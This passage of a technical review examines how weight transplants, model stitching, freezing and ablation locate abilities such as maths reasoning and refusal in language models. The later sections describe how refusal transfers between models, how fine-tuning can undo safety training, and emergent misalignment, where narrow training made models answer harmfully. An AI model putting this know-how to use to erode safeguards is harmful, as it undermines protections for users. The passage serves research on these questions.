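A hybrid can combine a base model with its fine-tuned version, or two checkpoints of a model that learned one thing and then forgot it while learning another.

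Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers with a single attention layer and an MLP on random sequences of 100 binary digits. Halfway through training, they replaced all the sequences with new random ones. By the end, the models could predict the new sequences but no longer the old ones. They then combined the final attention weights with the MLP saved just before the switch, and tested this hybrid on the old sequences without further training. The hybrid predicted them better than chance.

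The hybrid differs from the final model only in its MLP, so the change to the MLP must have caused at least part of the forgetting. The old MLP contains information about the old sequences that the newer attention can still use. This agrees with the results of Peng and colleagues, who could still recover part of the memory after wiping the attention matrices, but the transplant required no retraining.

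The text reports no exact figure, only that the hybrid did better than chance. Guessing gets half of all binary digits right, so a model could beat chance without reproducing a single sequence. The newer attention had also trained on the old sequences during the first half, so it may still have stored them. The final model's failure doesn't rule this out, because a memory in attention could be useless without the matching MLP. Testing the opposite hybrid, with old attention and the newer MLP, would help to settle this. If it stayed at chance while the first hybrid did well, the case for the MLP would be much stronger.

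The two halves probably still fit together because attention gives the MLP a description of each sequence in a consistent format. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy found that the attention heads read from fixed positions, whatever the sequence, so this format remains useful when the sequences change. When they froze attention and trained only the MLP on new sequences, the models memorized more of them if a simple classifier could use attention's output to tell sequences apart. Attention had learned a general way to present sequences, and the second half of training apparently did not change that format enough to make the old MLP unusable.

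### Why unrelated networks don't fit together

All of these transplants involve models with a common history. Without one, a transplant can fail even when the two networks are the same in every respect that matters. A network with one hidden layer computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices and $\sigma$ applies the non-linear function to each neuron. If $P$ is a matrix that puts the neurons in a different order, then

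$$W_2 P^{\top}\, \sigma(P W_1 x) = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 x)$$

The original and reordered networks give the same output for every input. But transplanting only the reordered first layer into the original produces a hybrid that computes $W_2\,\sigma(P W_1 x)$, in which each weight in $W_2$ multiplies the wrong neuron's output. The transplant fails even though the donor layer contains the same neurons as the layer it replaced. A layer of 256 neurons has more than $10^{506}$ possible orders, and nothing makes two training runs that start from different random weights arrive at the same one.

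Copying an entire MLP avoids this problem for its own neurons, because both of its matrices are copied together. The MLP still reads from and writes to the recipient's residual stream, and in an unrelated model the numbers in that stream can mean something different.

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the fine-tuned model inherits their order. Transplants may be less reliable between networks that share only their random starting weights. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) cites work by Frankle and colleagues showing that when two networks share their starting weights and the first part of training, then train on examples in different orders, any weighted average of the two also performs well. This suggests that early training determines much of how a network arranges its features. It doesn't guarantee that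 a hybrid will work, because a hybrid takes each weight entirely from one network or the other instead of averaging them.

### Stitching with a trained connecting layer

Researchers can join unrelated networks if they add a layer that translates between them. This is called model stitching. If $f_{\le i}$ is the first $i$ layers of one network and $g_{>j}$ is everything after layer $j$ in another, the stitched network is

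$$g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}$$

which means that the input passes through $f_{\le i}$, then the connecting layer $T$, then $g_{>j}$. The experimenter freezes both networks and trains only $T$, which is usually restricted to a linear map plus a constant.

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the method with image classifiers. They replaced the lower layers of AlexNet, an early deep network for recognising photographs, with those of another network trained on the same images. When they joined the two parts directly, the hybrid misclassified more than 99% of images. With a trained connecting layer, the error was 43% for a join after the first layer, the same as AlexNet's, and 50% for a join after the fifth. When the lower layers came from a network trained to recognise places instead of objects, the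 error for a join after the fifth layer was 65%.

The direct join is the clearest example of why a failed transplant does not necessarily mean that information is missing. Both networks had learned to classify the same images, and a linear map recovered most of the lost performance.

The connecting layer has been trained on the task, however, so it might supply part of the ability itself. Bansal and colleagues checked this by stitching the lower layers of an untrained, random network to the upper layers of a trained one. Error rose sharply, especially when the random part was deep, so the connecting layer could not supply the ability alone. Joining two trained networks with different random starting weights raised error much less, by at most 3 percentage points on CIFAR10. The control also ruled out retraining the upper layers, because accuracy might then be similar whether the lower layers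 were trained or random.

Random lower layers are a rather easy control to beat. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched models from entirely different tasks and kinds of data into image classifiers, and even did so with clustered random noise. Presumably the clusters corresponded to the classes, so the connecting layer only had to map each cluster to a place that the classifier already associated with the right answer. Since the noise contained no information about what the images look like, a successful stitch clearly doesn't require that information.

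Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, devised a simple test of whether stitching measures similarity. They joined layers within the same network and checked whether each layer appeared most similar to itself, as it always should. With a connecting layer trained on the task, this was true only 64% of the time in a ResNet and 24% in a vision transformer. The training had started from a connecting layer that passed the test every time, so training on the task must have caused the errors.

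Their explanation is that the connecting layer produces activations that are unlike any the upper layers normally receive but happen to lead to the right answers. *Model Stitching* (2023) found that late layers could replace much earlier ones with little loss of accuracy, and similarly suggests that the connecting layer may generate a generic, unrealistic set of features for each class.

Balogh and Jelasity prefer to train the connecting layer to reproduce the recipient's own activations, without using the labels, so that it can't learn the task directly. The drawback is that this training penalizes every difference between activations, including those that don't affect the output of the upper layers. In a related experiment, Lenc and Vedaldi trained linear maps to undo the effect of turning images upside down. From the third layer on, maps trained to match activations reproduced them more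 closely than maps trained on the task, but gave a higher classification error.

A transplant between a base model and its fine-tuned version is much easier to interpret than a stitch when the question is where an ability is stored. The transplant needs no connecting layer, so any new behaviour has to come from the copied weights working with the base model. With a stitch, the ability could also be in the connecting layer. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, presented in 2026, also reports that networks can stitch together well even when they rely on different cues in the input.

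### Transplants as a substitute for training

Some recent papers treat transplants as a practical way to improve a model. In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) copied weight matrices between two versions of Microsoft's small Phi model, Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, with no training afterwards. They ran both models on maths problems, ranked the matrices by how much the size of their outputs differed between the two, and copied the top 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 from the higher-scoring model into the other. The table shows the best of these five settings for each limit on answer length.

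| Answer limit (tokens) | Recipient before | Donor | Recipient after | Matrices copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6% | 8% | 12% | 16 |
| 64 | 16% | 20% | 20% | 16 |
| 128 | 16% | 30% | 26% | 64 |
| 256 | 34% | 34% | 36% | 8 |
| 512 | 36% | 40% | 40% | 8 |

Yoon and colleagues describe the first row as a recovery of 300%, because the recipient gained 6 points and the original gap was 2. But the test had only 50 problems, so the recipient went from three correct answers to six, and the donor had four. The biggest gain in the table, from 16% to 26%, amounts to five more correct answers. Yoon and colleagues also chose the number of matrices by its score on these same 50 problems, so chance could account for much of the improvement.

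The result with the biggest gain also isn't very local. It came from copying 64 matrices, which is half the network, going by Phi-3-mini's published design of 128 matrices of that kind. Replacing that many would be expected to make the base model behave more like the fine-tuned one.

It is also unclear whether the transplant moved mathematical ability. A limit of 32 or 128 tokens cuts off many answers before the model reaches a result, and both models did far better with a higher limit. The transplant could therefore raise the recipient's score by making it reach its final answer sooner, without improving its maths. Ranking matrices by their outputs also has the same problem as using activations, because a matrix can produce different outputs in the two models only because its input differs.

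The experiment does show that parts of these two models are compatible. If their residual streams encoded information differently, copying 64 matrices should have ruined the recipient. The newer Phi model probably inherited much of its internal organization from the older one or from a common ancestor. Yoon and colleagues also report improvements from transplants between Gemma 2 and its instruction-tuned version, which certainly share a starting point.

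Sun and colleagues have a stronger practical result, although they blended weights rather than copying them. They took models that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama 2 for code, mathematics and instruction following. For each head and neuron, they gave more influence to the model in which it had the higher recovery score. Merging all three models this way gave an average score of 37.8 over six tests, compared with 37.0 for the best competing method. Their method had the best average in three of the four combinations of models they tried.

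Even this doesn't show that the scores locate abilities correctly. When they merged only the code and instruction models, the result scored 54% on following instructions and plain averaging scored 40%, but the instruction model itself had scored 36%. Since the merged model did better than the model that was supposed to supply the ability, merging did something other than transfer it faithfully.

### What a failed transplant can mean

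A transplant can fail because the recipient lacks supporting parts, as in the Nobel example, and this happened in one version of the film experiments. Nief and colleagues moved the fact-specific output matrices and MLPs into the original base model, which had not learned the format of the test sentences. Recall worked only if they also supplied attention weights from the model that had learned the format, both at the actor's name and at the last word. An experimenter who had transplanted only the output matrices and MLPs might have concluded that the facts were stored elsewhere.

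That experiment also suggests fine-tuning the recipient first on the same kind of material, but without the particular facts. The recipient should then have the supporting parts in place. If the transplant still fails, missing support becomes a less likely explanation. Transplanting larger groups of components also helps, because a component that does nothing alone may work when transplanted with the ones it depends on.

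Testing the hybrid on unrelated tasks is also useful. If it can no longer write ordinary sentences, the transplanted weights are incompatible with the rest of the model, and the failed transplant reveals little about where the behaviour was stored. If it works normally and lacks only the behaviour, the new weights haven't broken the base model, but they may still depend on something the base model lacks. These checks matter most when someone uses a transplant to argue that a broad ability such as reasoning, or a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, is located in one component.

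## A test case: does reasoning sit in one attention matrix?

A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers, which greatly improves its scores in mathematics. In *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, Shao and Wu (2025) asked which component is responsible for the improvement. They compared, transplanted, froze and destroyed weights to test the hypothesis that one kind of attention matrix, the output matrix, is the only or at least the most important module for reasoning. Few papers apply so many methods to one hypothesis, so this one is useful for checking what each method can establish.

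### What the output matrix does

An attention head collects information from other tokens as a weighted average of their value vectors. The layer then multiplies the results of all its heads by an output matrix and adds the product to the residual stream. This matrix determines how strongly and in what form each head's result enters the stream, and therefore what later layers can do with it. Every layer has its own output matrix, and the hypothesis is about all of them together.

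How much a head has learned in this matrix is not entirely well defined. If a single head has value matrix $W_V$ and output matrix $W_O$, then for any invertible matrix $R$,

$$W_O W_V = (W_O R^{-1})(R W_V)$$

The head on the right has different weights in both matrices but does exactly the same thing. So how its learning is divided between the two matrices depends partly on which of these equivalent versions training happens to produce.

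### The largest change in weights

Shao and Wu compared Qwen and Llama models with versions that the company DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions written by its reasoning model R1, a method known as distillation. For each kind of matrix, they measured the total size of the change in its weights. The output matrix changed second most in the model with 1.5 billion weights and most in all the larger ones, up to 70 billion. In the models with 14 and 32 billion weights, it changed at least twice as much as any other kind, even though each MLP matrix in the 32-billion-weight model has over five times as many weights whose changes could add up.

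But earlier experiments found that how far weights move is a poor guide to what matters, and newer evidence on reasoning supports this. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, transplanted blocks of layers from reasoning-trained models into instruction-tuned ones. In all 18 comparisons, blocks chosen because their weights had changed most gave lower maths scores than same-sized blocks chosen from changes in activations.

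Shao and Wu's comparison also lacks a control. DeepSeek's training changed the models' style and answer length as well as their reasoning. If the output matrix also changes most when a model learns to write poetry, its large change has little to do with reasoning. The weight differences are a good reason to test the output matrix, but they don't establish any of the four claims about location.

### Four more problems out of thirty

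The transplant is a more direct test. Shao and Wu copied one kind of component at a time from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-weight model into its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, without further training. They tested the hybrids on AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American mathematics competition.

| Weights copied into the base model | Accuracy | Problems solved | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
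| None | 0.067 | 2 | 2,421 |
| Output matrices | 0.200 | 6 | 5,418 |
| Query, key and value matrices | 0.000 | 0 | 2,058 |
| MLPs | 0.000 | 0 | 15,532 |
| All (the donor) | 0.233 | 7 | 11,892 |

The output matrices hold only about 4% of this model's weights, going by its published design, so it is remarkable that the hybrid came within one problem of the donor. But the hybrid solved only four more problems than the base model. In the most favourable case, it still solved both problems the base model had solved, so the only changes were four gains. If the transplant had no real effect and gains and losses were equally likely, all four changes would be gains one time in 16.

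Scores on this test also depend on how the experimenter runs the model. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-billion-weight Qwen base model on the same 30 problems. It solved five when it always chose the most likely token, but an average of three when it chose tokens partly at random. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) reports a score of 28.3% for the donor, or an average of 8.5 problems instead of seven. Repeating the transplant with many samples per problem and problems from several years of the competition would give a much clearer answer.

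The zeros for the other components are weak evidence that reasoning does not sit in them. The hybrid with new MLPs repeated phrases about walking speeds until it had written over 15,000 tokens, so the transplant had broken the model. The MLPs make up about three quarters of the model's weights, and replacing that much leaves far more room for mismatch than replacing 4%.

The result therefore gives some support to a sufficiency claim for this recipient. In models with 7 billion weights or more, transplanting the output matrices no longer notably improved performance on hard maths problems. Shao and Wu attributed this to a mismatch in the normalization weights, which rescale the residual stream before each sublayer and differ more between the larger models. When they transplanted the normalization weights too, the hybrid still failed to reason well. They then suggested that the rest of the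 base model was incompatible with the new normalization weights.

That may be right, since transplants depend on compatibility. But transplanting the output matrices alone had made the larger models' answers longer without lowering their accuracy, so the transplanted weights evidently worked well enough in the base model to change its behaviour. This fits a simpler explanation, that the weights tend to make models write longer solutions, which helps some models and not others.

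### Training the output matrices

For larger models, Shao and Wu turned to freezing. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions and let only some of its weights change. In every version of the experiment, they trained the embeddings, the normalization weights and the output head (the matrix that turns the final residual stream into scores for the next token). Training did not converge when they froze the embeddings and output head. They tested the models on MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 difficult science questions) as well as AIME.

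| Also trained | Trainable weights (billions) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before fine-tuning | – | 0.167 | 0.836 | 0.485 |
| Nothing else | 1.5 | 0.200 | 0.756 | 0.444 |
| Output matrices | 3.2 | 0.367 | 0.890 | 0.520 |
| All attention matrices | 5.6 | 0.300 | 0.886 | 0.525 |
| Everything | 32.8 | 0.367 | 0.906 | 0.591 |

The paper's best evidence is that adding the output matrices, which hold about 5% of the weights, raised the AIME score from six problems to 11, the same as full training. Adding the other attention matrices brought no clear benefit, which fits the earlier finding that transformers can learn a good deal with random, frozen query and key matrices. In a 14-billion-weight model, training the output matrices again matched full training on AIME, with eight problems each.

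On the two larger tests, however, full training did better. Training the output matrices achieved about three quarters of full training's improvement on MATH-500 and about a third on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA gap (0.520 against 0.591) amounts to 14 questions, so it is also uncertain, but the 14-billion-weight model has a gap in the same direction.

Some of the benefit of training the output matrices may also come from repairing damage done by training the other weights. Training only the embeddings, output head and normalization weights lowered the MATH-500 score by 8 points. Training the output matrices as well raised it by 13.4 points from there, but 8 of those points only restored the original score. No arm tested what the output matrices can learn when the embeddings and head stay fixed.

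The experiment supports the claim that a model can acquire much of the improvement without changing its MLPs or its other attention matrices. It can't show that the output matrices are special, because the May 2025 preprint doesn't include a run that trains the MLPs while attention stays frozen. Shao and Wu argue that full training used the MLPs to memorize the 1,000 solutions, since its training loss showed signs of overfitting. But the fully trained model scored at least as well on every test, so any memorization did not prevent it from learning to reason.

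Experiments with small adapters suggest that the missing arm is important. Thinking Machines found that MLP-only adapters beat attention-only ones of about the same size, and that adding attention adapters to the MLP ones brought no further benefit. Judging by their size, the attention adapters covered the output matrices too. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) reports that adapting only the MLPs did about as well as adapting every layer type on most of its maths tests. MLPs can therefore learn this material too, so the ability to learn it doesn't identify a single location.

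### Destroying modules and reading a conversation

In the last experiment, Shao and Wu destroyed one kind of matrix at a time in blocks 5 to 30 of Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 blocks. They either set the weights to zero or re-randomized them, then judged the model's reply to an ordinary request. They avoided the first and last blocks because damage there always produced nonsense. The reply stayed sensible when they destroyed the output matrices by either method, but became nonsense when they destroyed the query matrices, the key matrices or any of the three MLP matrices. They conjecture that the output matrices are mainly responsible for reasoning and the other modules for conversation.

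The results for attention don't support that division. Query and key matrices affect the rest of the network only through the output matrix, so zeroing the output matrix disables them too. The model could still converse after that change. Zeroing the query matrix instead makes all the attention scores equal, so each head takes an unweighted average over the text so far, and the output matrix writes that average into the residual stream. Bad attention probably does more harm in these blocks than no attention.

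The test also measured simple conversation, while the hypothesis is about reasoning. The result suggests that the output matrices in these blocks are unnecessary for simple conversation. The paper gives only one example, though Shao and Wu say that others looked similar. To show that the matrices are necessary for reasoning, an experimenter would have to remove the learned ones from a reasoning model and measure how well it does maths.

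Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, come closest to doing this. They took DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B and replaced the output matrix of one layer at a time with the original Llama's. Accuracy on school maths problems fell by up to 0.06, and the losses came from swaps in early and middle layers. Copying single output matrices from the distilled model into the original brought slight gains in the middle layers. This suggests that training put something useful into these matrices, even in a model of 8 billion weights. But Song and colleagues swapped no other kind of matrix this way, so we can't tell whether 0.06 is a large effect or about what swapping any matrix would cause.

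### Other proposed locations

Other researchers locate mathematical reasoning in particular layers. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) zeroed each layer of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in turn. Removing layer 23 from Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 from Llama, reduced maths accuracy by 60% to 80%, while removing single layers did much less harm to trivia accuracy. The same layers were critical in the base models and in versions trained by instruction tuning, distillation or reinforcement learning. If this result holds, the layers that maths depends on were in place before any reasoning training, and a large change in the output matrices could only have modified an existing system.

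The output matrix is not always the vital part of those layers. Disabling attention in Llama's layer 18 had little effect, while disabling the MLP did as much damage as removing the whole layer. In Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15, both attention and the MLP contributed.

These layers probably do not contain reasoning as such. In the example Nepal and colleagues give, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes and the model must work out how long 120 pages will take. Without layer 23, Qwen still correctly sets up the division of 120 by 0.4, but miscalculates the result as 2,400 instead of 300. A maths solution is also easier to ruin than a trivia answer, because one wrong step is enough.

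Lee and colleagues provide stronger evidence for sufficiency, but for whole layers. They compared how each layer's activations related to those elsewhere in the network before and after reasoning training, then chose blocks of neighbouring layers where these relationships had changed most. The blocks made up 15% to 35% of the layers. Copying them into six instruction-tuned models raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 4.2 percentage points on average, although two of the models did slightly worse. Copying equally large blocks from elsewhere lowered accuracy. Making the original models write longer answers did not consistently reproduce the gains, so length probably does not fully explain them.

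The chosen block depended on the text used to find it. When Lee and colleagues used AIME 2025 problems instead of easier ones, none of the six new blocks overlapped the original, and only one of them beat the average of randomly placed blocks on those same problems. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) also uses transplants of whole layers, and places an English-trained model's reasoning advantage over a French-trained one in layers 13 to 22 of Qwen3-8B.

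Studies of smaller components disagree about the roles of attention and MLPs. *Can MLLMs Absorb Math Reasoning Abilities from LLMs as Free Lunch?* (2025) selects weights for transferring maths ability and finds most of them in MLPs, mainly in later layers. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that new attention heads become important after training in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and in the distilled model that Shao and Wu used as their donor. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds important heads, but it examines only attention, so it could not have identified important MLPs.

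### Does training create reasoning or elicit it?

How to interpret a successful transplant depends on what the recipient could already do. If reasoning training mostly makes a model use abilities it already has, the transplanted weights may do little more than trigger those abilities, which would be spread through the rest of the base model.

Good evidence for this view comes from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model that Shao and Wu used as their recipient. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school maths problems that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29.

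Small changes to a base model's answers can also recover much of the benefit of training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues let a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever their top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. Making the base model begin with "Alright" raised accuracy to 13.2%. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens can bring a base model close to its trained counterpart. Since one word produced about a third of the gain, a transplant could produce a similar gain by changing how the model starts its answers.

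Training can also create abilities, at least on artificial tasks. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-weight model failed to fully solve a family of programming puzzles in 128 attempts, but solved them every time after reinforcement learning in stages. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) taught models random lookup tables and how to apply them one after another. A teacher model then corrected these models' attempts at branching calculations, which require holding intermediate results for later. Accuracy on new kinds of branching calculation rose to 79.1%, compared with 0.7% when the teacher lacked the skill. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the outcome depends on how close the base model is to solving the task before training.

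Most of the evidence for elicitation comes from reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek made Shao and Wu's donor by distillation, which may have different effects. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) measures how well a base model predicts the reasoning that trained models write. Reinforcement learning barely changed this, but distillation made the reasoning markedly harder for the base model to predict. The donor may therefore have learned more than when to use old abilities. Showing that its output matrices hold any new ability would require a transplant that lets the base model solve problems it otherwise fails even with many attempts.

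## Where refusal and misaligned behaviour are located

A model that reliably solves new maths problems must be able to do maths, but no test measures a model's values as directly. A value, in the ordinary sense, is a lasting preference that guides choices in many situations, including unfamiliar ones. Safety experiments measure narrower things. Some count how often a model refuses harmful requests. Others ask it a few open questions and have another language model judge whether the answers are misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. Still others compare the probabilities the model assigns to a good and a bad answer prepared in advance.

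Measures of refusal and misaligned behaviour can disagree. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice. The model began to give misaligned answers to harmless questions, but a standard test of harmful requests showed no strong change. A component that controls one of these behaviours may therefore have little to do with the other, and finding it does not establish where the model stores a value.

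### Transplanting refusal

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) transplanted weights from safety-trained models into models without that training, using two pairs of models. In the Qwen pair, the recipient is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, and the donor is RealSafe-R1-7B, a version of the recipient trained further on about 15,000 safety examples. In the Llama pair, the recipient is Llama-3.1-8B and the donor is saferlhf_ultra_sft, a safety-tuned model.

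The test used up to 30 harmful requests from each of three collections, all of which the donor refused and the recipient answered. Explicit refusals in the hybrids' replies were counted by hand. Because the donor starts at 30 out of 30 and the recipient at 0, the scores measure how much of the disagreement a transplant closes rather than ordinary refusal rates. The scores also can't be used to tell whether a hybrid has stopped refusing requests that both original models refuse.

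In the Qwen pair, transplanting all the MLPs produced 19 refusals out of 30 on the TwinPrompt collection, while transplanting all the attention matrices produced 5. Transplanting the MLPs also worked better on the other two collections and in the Llama pair. Zong and colleagues tried a new set of 100 requests with the Qwen pair only, and transplanting the MLPs produced 61 refusals, while transplanting the attention matrices produced 8.

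The donor's MLPs don't account for all of its refusals. The donor refused all 100 requests during selection, but the hybrid with the donor's MLPs refused only 61. The hybrid's attention, embeddings, output head and normalization weights came from the recipient. The donor's versions of these parts may together account for up to 39 refusals, but the experiment doesn't show how many of those depend on attention.

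### More weights or a special role

MLPs also hold most of the weights. The Qwen pair descends from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the layer sizes in Hugging Face's *Qwen2.5-Math-7B / config.json* imply 203.7 million MLP weights and 29.4 million attention weights per layer, a ratio of 6.9. Replacing all the MLPs therefore changes 5.7 billion weights, compared with 0.82 billion for all the attention.

Zong and colleagues don't correct for this, but their results allow a fairer comparison. They also transplanted the MLPs in blocks of four layers, and one block has 0.81 billion weights, almost exactly as many as all the attention weights in the network. The table gives the number of refusals in the Qwen pair.

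| Requests | All attention (0.82 billion weights) | One MLP block (0.81 billion), worst to best | All MLPs (5.7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt (30) | 5 | 1 to 7 | 19 |
| SGXSTest (30) | 2 | 0 to 3 | 17 |
| AdvBench (30) | 10 | 4 to 10 | 27 |
| Larger set (100) | 8 | 4 to 13 | 61 |

At equal size, attention did about as well as a typical MLP block. The result was similar for the Llama pair. Going by Llama's published design, its attention has nearly as many weights as two MLP blocks. Zong and colleagues' best pairs of blocks produced 4, 1 and 2 refusals on the three collections, compared with 5, 0 and 0 for attention.

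The match isn't perfect, because the attention weights came from every layer, while each block came from only four neighbouring layers. A better control would take the MLPs from four layers spread through the network. Still, most of the transferable change is in the MLPs, but so are most of the weights, and these results give no reason to think that an MLP weight matters more for refusal than an attention weight.

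### Layers 8 to 11

Zong and colleagues ran a greedy search to find the most important blocks. They transplanted each MLP block alone and kept the one that produced the most refusals, then repeatedly added whichever remaining block helped most until they had transplanted them all. They ran the search once for each of the six combinations of model pair and collection. The block covering layers 8 to 11 came first every time, and they conclude that refusal is concentrated there.

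In four of the searches, this block produced only one more refusal than the next best block. In the other two it tied with other blocks, and Zong and colleagues broke the ties by counting replies that were safe without being explicit refusals. For the Llama pair on SGXSTest, no single block produced any refusals.

The data also suggest how much such counts vary by chance. Each search ends with every MLP transplanted, so the three searches on the Qwen pair produce hybrids with identical weights. Zong and colleagues tested each hybrid on 30 harmless prompts from another benchmark, and the three hybrids refused 3, 3 and 6 of them. The models' text generation is partly random, which is probably enough to explain the difference. A lead of one refusal is well within that variation.

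The larger set has a similar problem. Transplanting all the attention, the first five layers, five middle layers or the last five layers gave 8 refusals out of 100 each. The recipient might score about the same if retested with no transplant, especially as Zong and colleagues allowed the hybrids longer answers than they had allowed when selecting the requests. Without that baseline, it is unclear whether these transplants moved any refusal. Transplanting layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals, and the next best block produced 11.

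The agreement between the searches is some evidence, because they would seldom pick the same block in two unrelated models by chance. But the three searches within a pair all start from the same single-block hybrids, so the evidence is closer to two observations than six. The results of transplanting half the network also fit poorly with refusal being located in layers 8 to 11. In the Qwen pair, transplanting the upper half produced 44 refusals, while transplanting the lower half, which includes those layers, produced only 24.

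In the Llama pair, refusal seems to be spread across several blocks. No single block produced more than 2 refusals on TwinPrompt, but all eight together produced 21. This resembles the two-weight network with a threshold of 1.0, in which neither weight is sufficient alone. The last block the search added raised the count from 12 to 21, though it produced none by itself.

### Blocks that reduce refusal, and refusals of harmless requests

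In five of the six searches, adding another block from the safety-trained model reduced the number of refusals at least once. In the Qwen pair on TwinPrompt, six blocks produced 24 refusals and all seven produced 19. In the Llama pair on SGXSTest, adding the seventh block reduced the count from 8 to 4.

Some of this is probably chance too. At every step but the last, the search keeps the best of several noisy scores, so its intermediate results tend to be slightly too high. On the larger set, the final drop was only from 64 to 61. If the interactions are real, however, how much one block contributes to refusal depends on which others are present, and no ranking of single blocks can capture that.

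The transplants also carried over mistakes. Zong and colleagues collected 100 harmless requests that the Qwen donor wrongly refused and the recipient answered. The hybrid with all the new MLPs refused 33 of them, while the hybrid with new attention refused 2. So the MLPs transferred about three fifths of the donor's correct refusals and a third of its mistaken ones. The transferred behaviour does distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but not very well.

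In this report's terms, these experiments show that the MLPs are largely sufficient for refusal in the Qwen recipient, on requests chosen because the two models disagreed about them. The paper says they show where safety-relevant information is stored, but that claim would require resetting the donor's MLPs to their old weights and then trying to recover its refusals by retraining on something else.

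### What else differs between donor and recipient

A transplant moves everything the donor learned, including things unrelated to safety. This is a minor problem in the Qwen pair, where the known difference is the safety training. It could be a major one in the Llama pair, where the donor and recipient may also differ in instruction training. According to Zong and colleagues and Featherless' *skyai798/saferlhf_ultra_sft* (2025), the developer tuned the donor from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Zong and colleagues call the recipient only "Llama-3.1-8B", the name of the version without that training.

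If the recipient is that plain version, the two models differ by all of Meta's instruction training as well as the safety tuning, so the transplant would also carry over the ability to hold a conversation and any refusals Meta had trained. This could also explain why single blocks had so little effect, since a model that barely responds as an assistant may need many changes before it refuses like one. Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the recipient would remove this doubt, just as Nief and colleagues used a recipient that already knew the test format.

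### Extending refusal to other languages

Safety training is mostly in English and protects models less well in many other languages. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, try to fix this by copying layers from a safety-trained model into models tuned for other languages. The hybrids gave less harmful answers on a multilingual test and did about as well as before on general tests. Copying layers can therefore transfer refusal to a model with rather different training.

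Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, edit a small set of "safety neurons". According to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), the edit maps the activations that harmful requests produce in a less common language into the region that English requests reach. If this is why the method works, the model could already refuse and lacked only the link between the request and the refusal.

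Changing a behaviour by editing weights doesn't always show where in the weights it is stored. *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) strengthens refusal by finding a direction in the model's activations, then slightly changing every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that each pushes the stream in that direction. The finding is about activations, and the edit is spread across the whole network by design.

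### Freezing safety-relevant parts

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model can weaken its refusals, even when the new data are harmless. If a small part of the network carries refusal, developers might prevent this weakening by freezing that part. Li and Kim tested the idea in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, which North Carolina State University publicised in 2026. They identified the units most critical for safety and froze them during fine-tuning. The models kept their safe behaviour while adapting to new tasks.

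This result is useful whether or not the frozen units store anything. But freezing any part of a network limits how far training can change it, so the right comparison is with a model that learned the new task equally well with the same number of randomly chosen units frozen. If refusal survives in both models, the choice of units made no difference.

Freezing also can't guarantee that refusal survives. In 2024, Wei and colleagues traced a model's safety to about 3% of its weights, but found that fine-tuning could still undo it when they froze those weights. This fits the earlier experiments with frozen attention, in which a head learned a new skill because its input changed, even though the matrices that direct it stayed frozen.

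### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues soon produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Because emergent misalignment affects many kinds of answer at once, it is a better place to look for something like a value than refusal, which is one specific behaviour.

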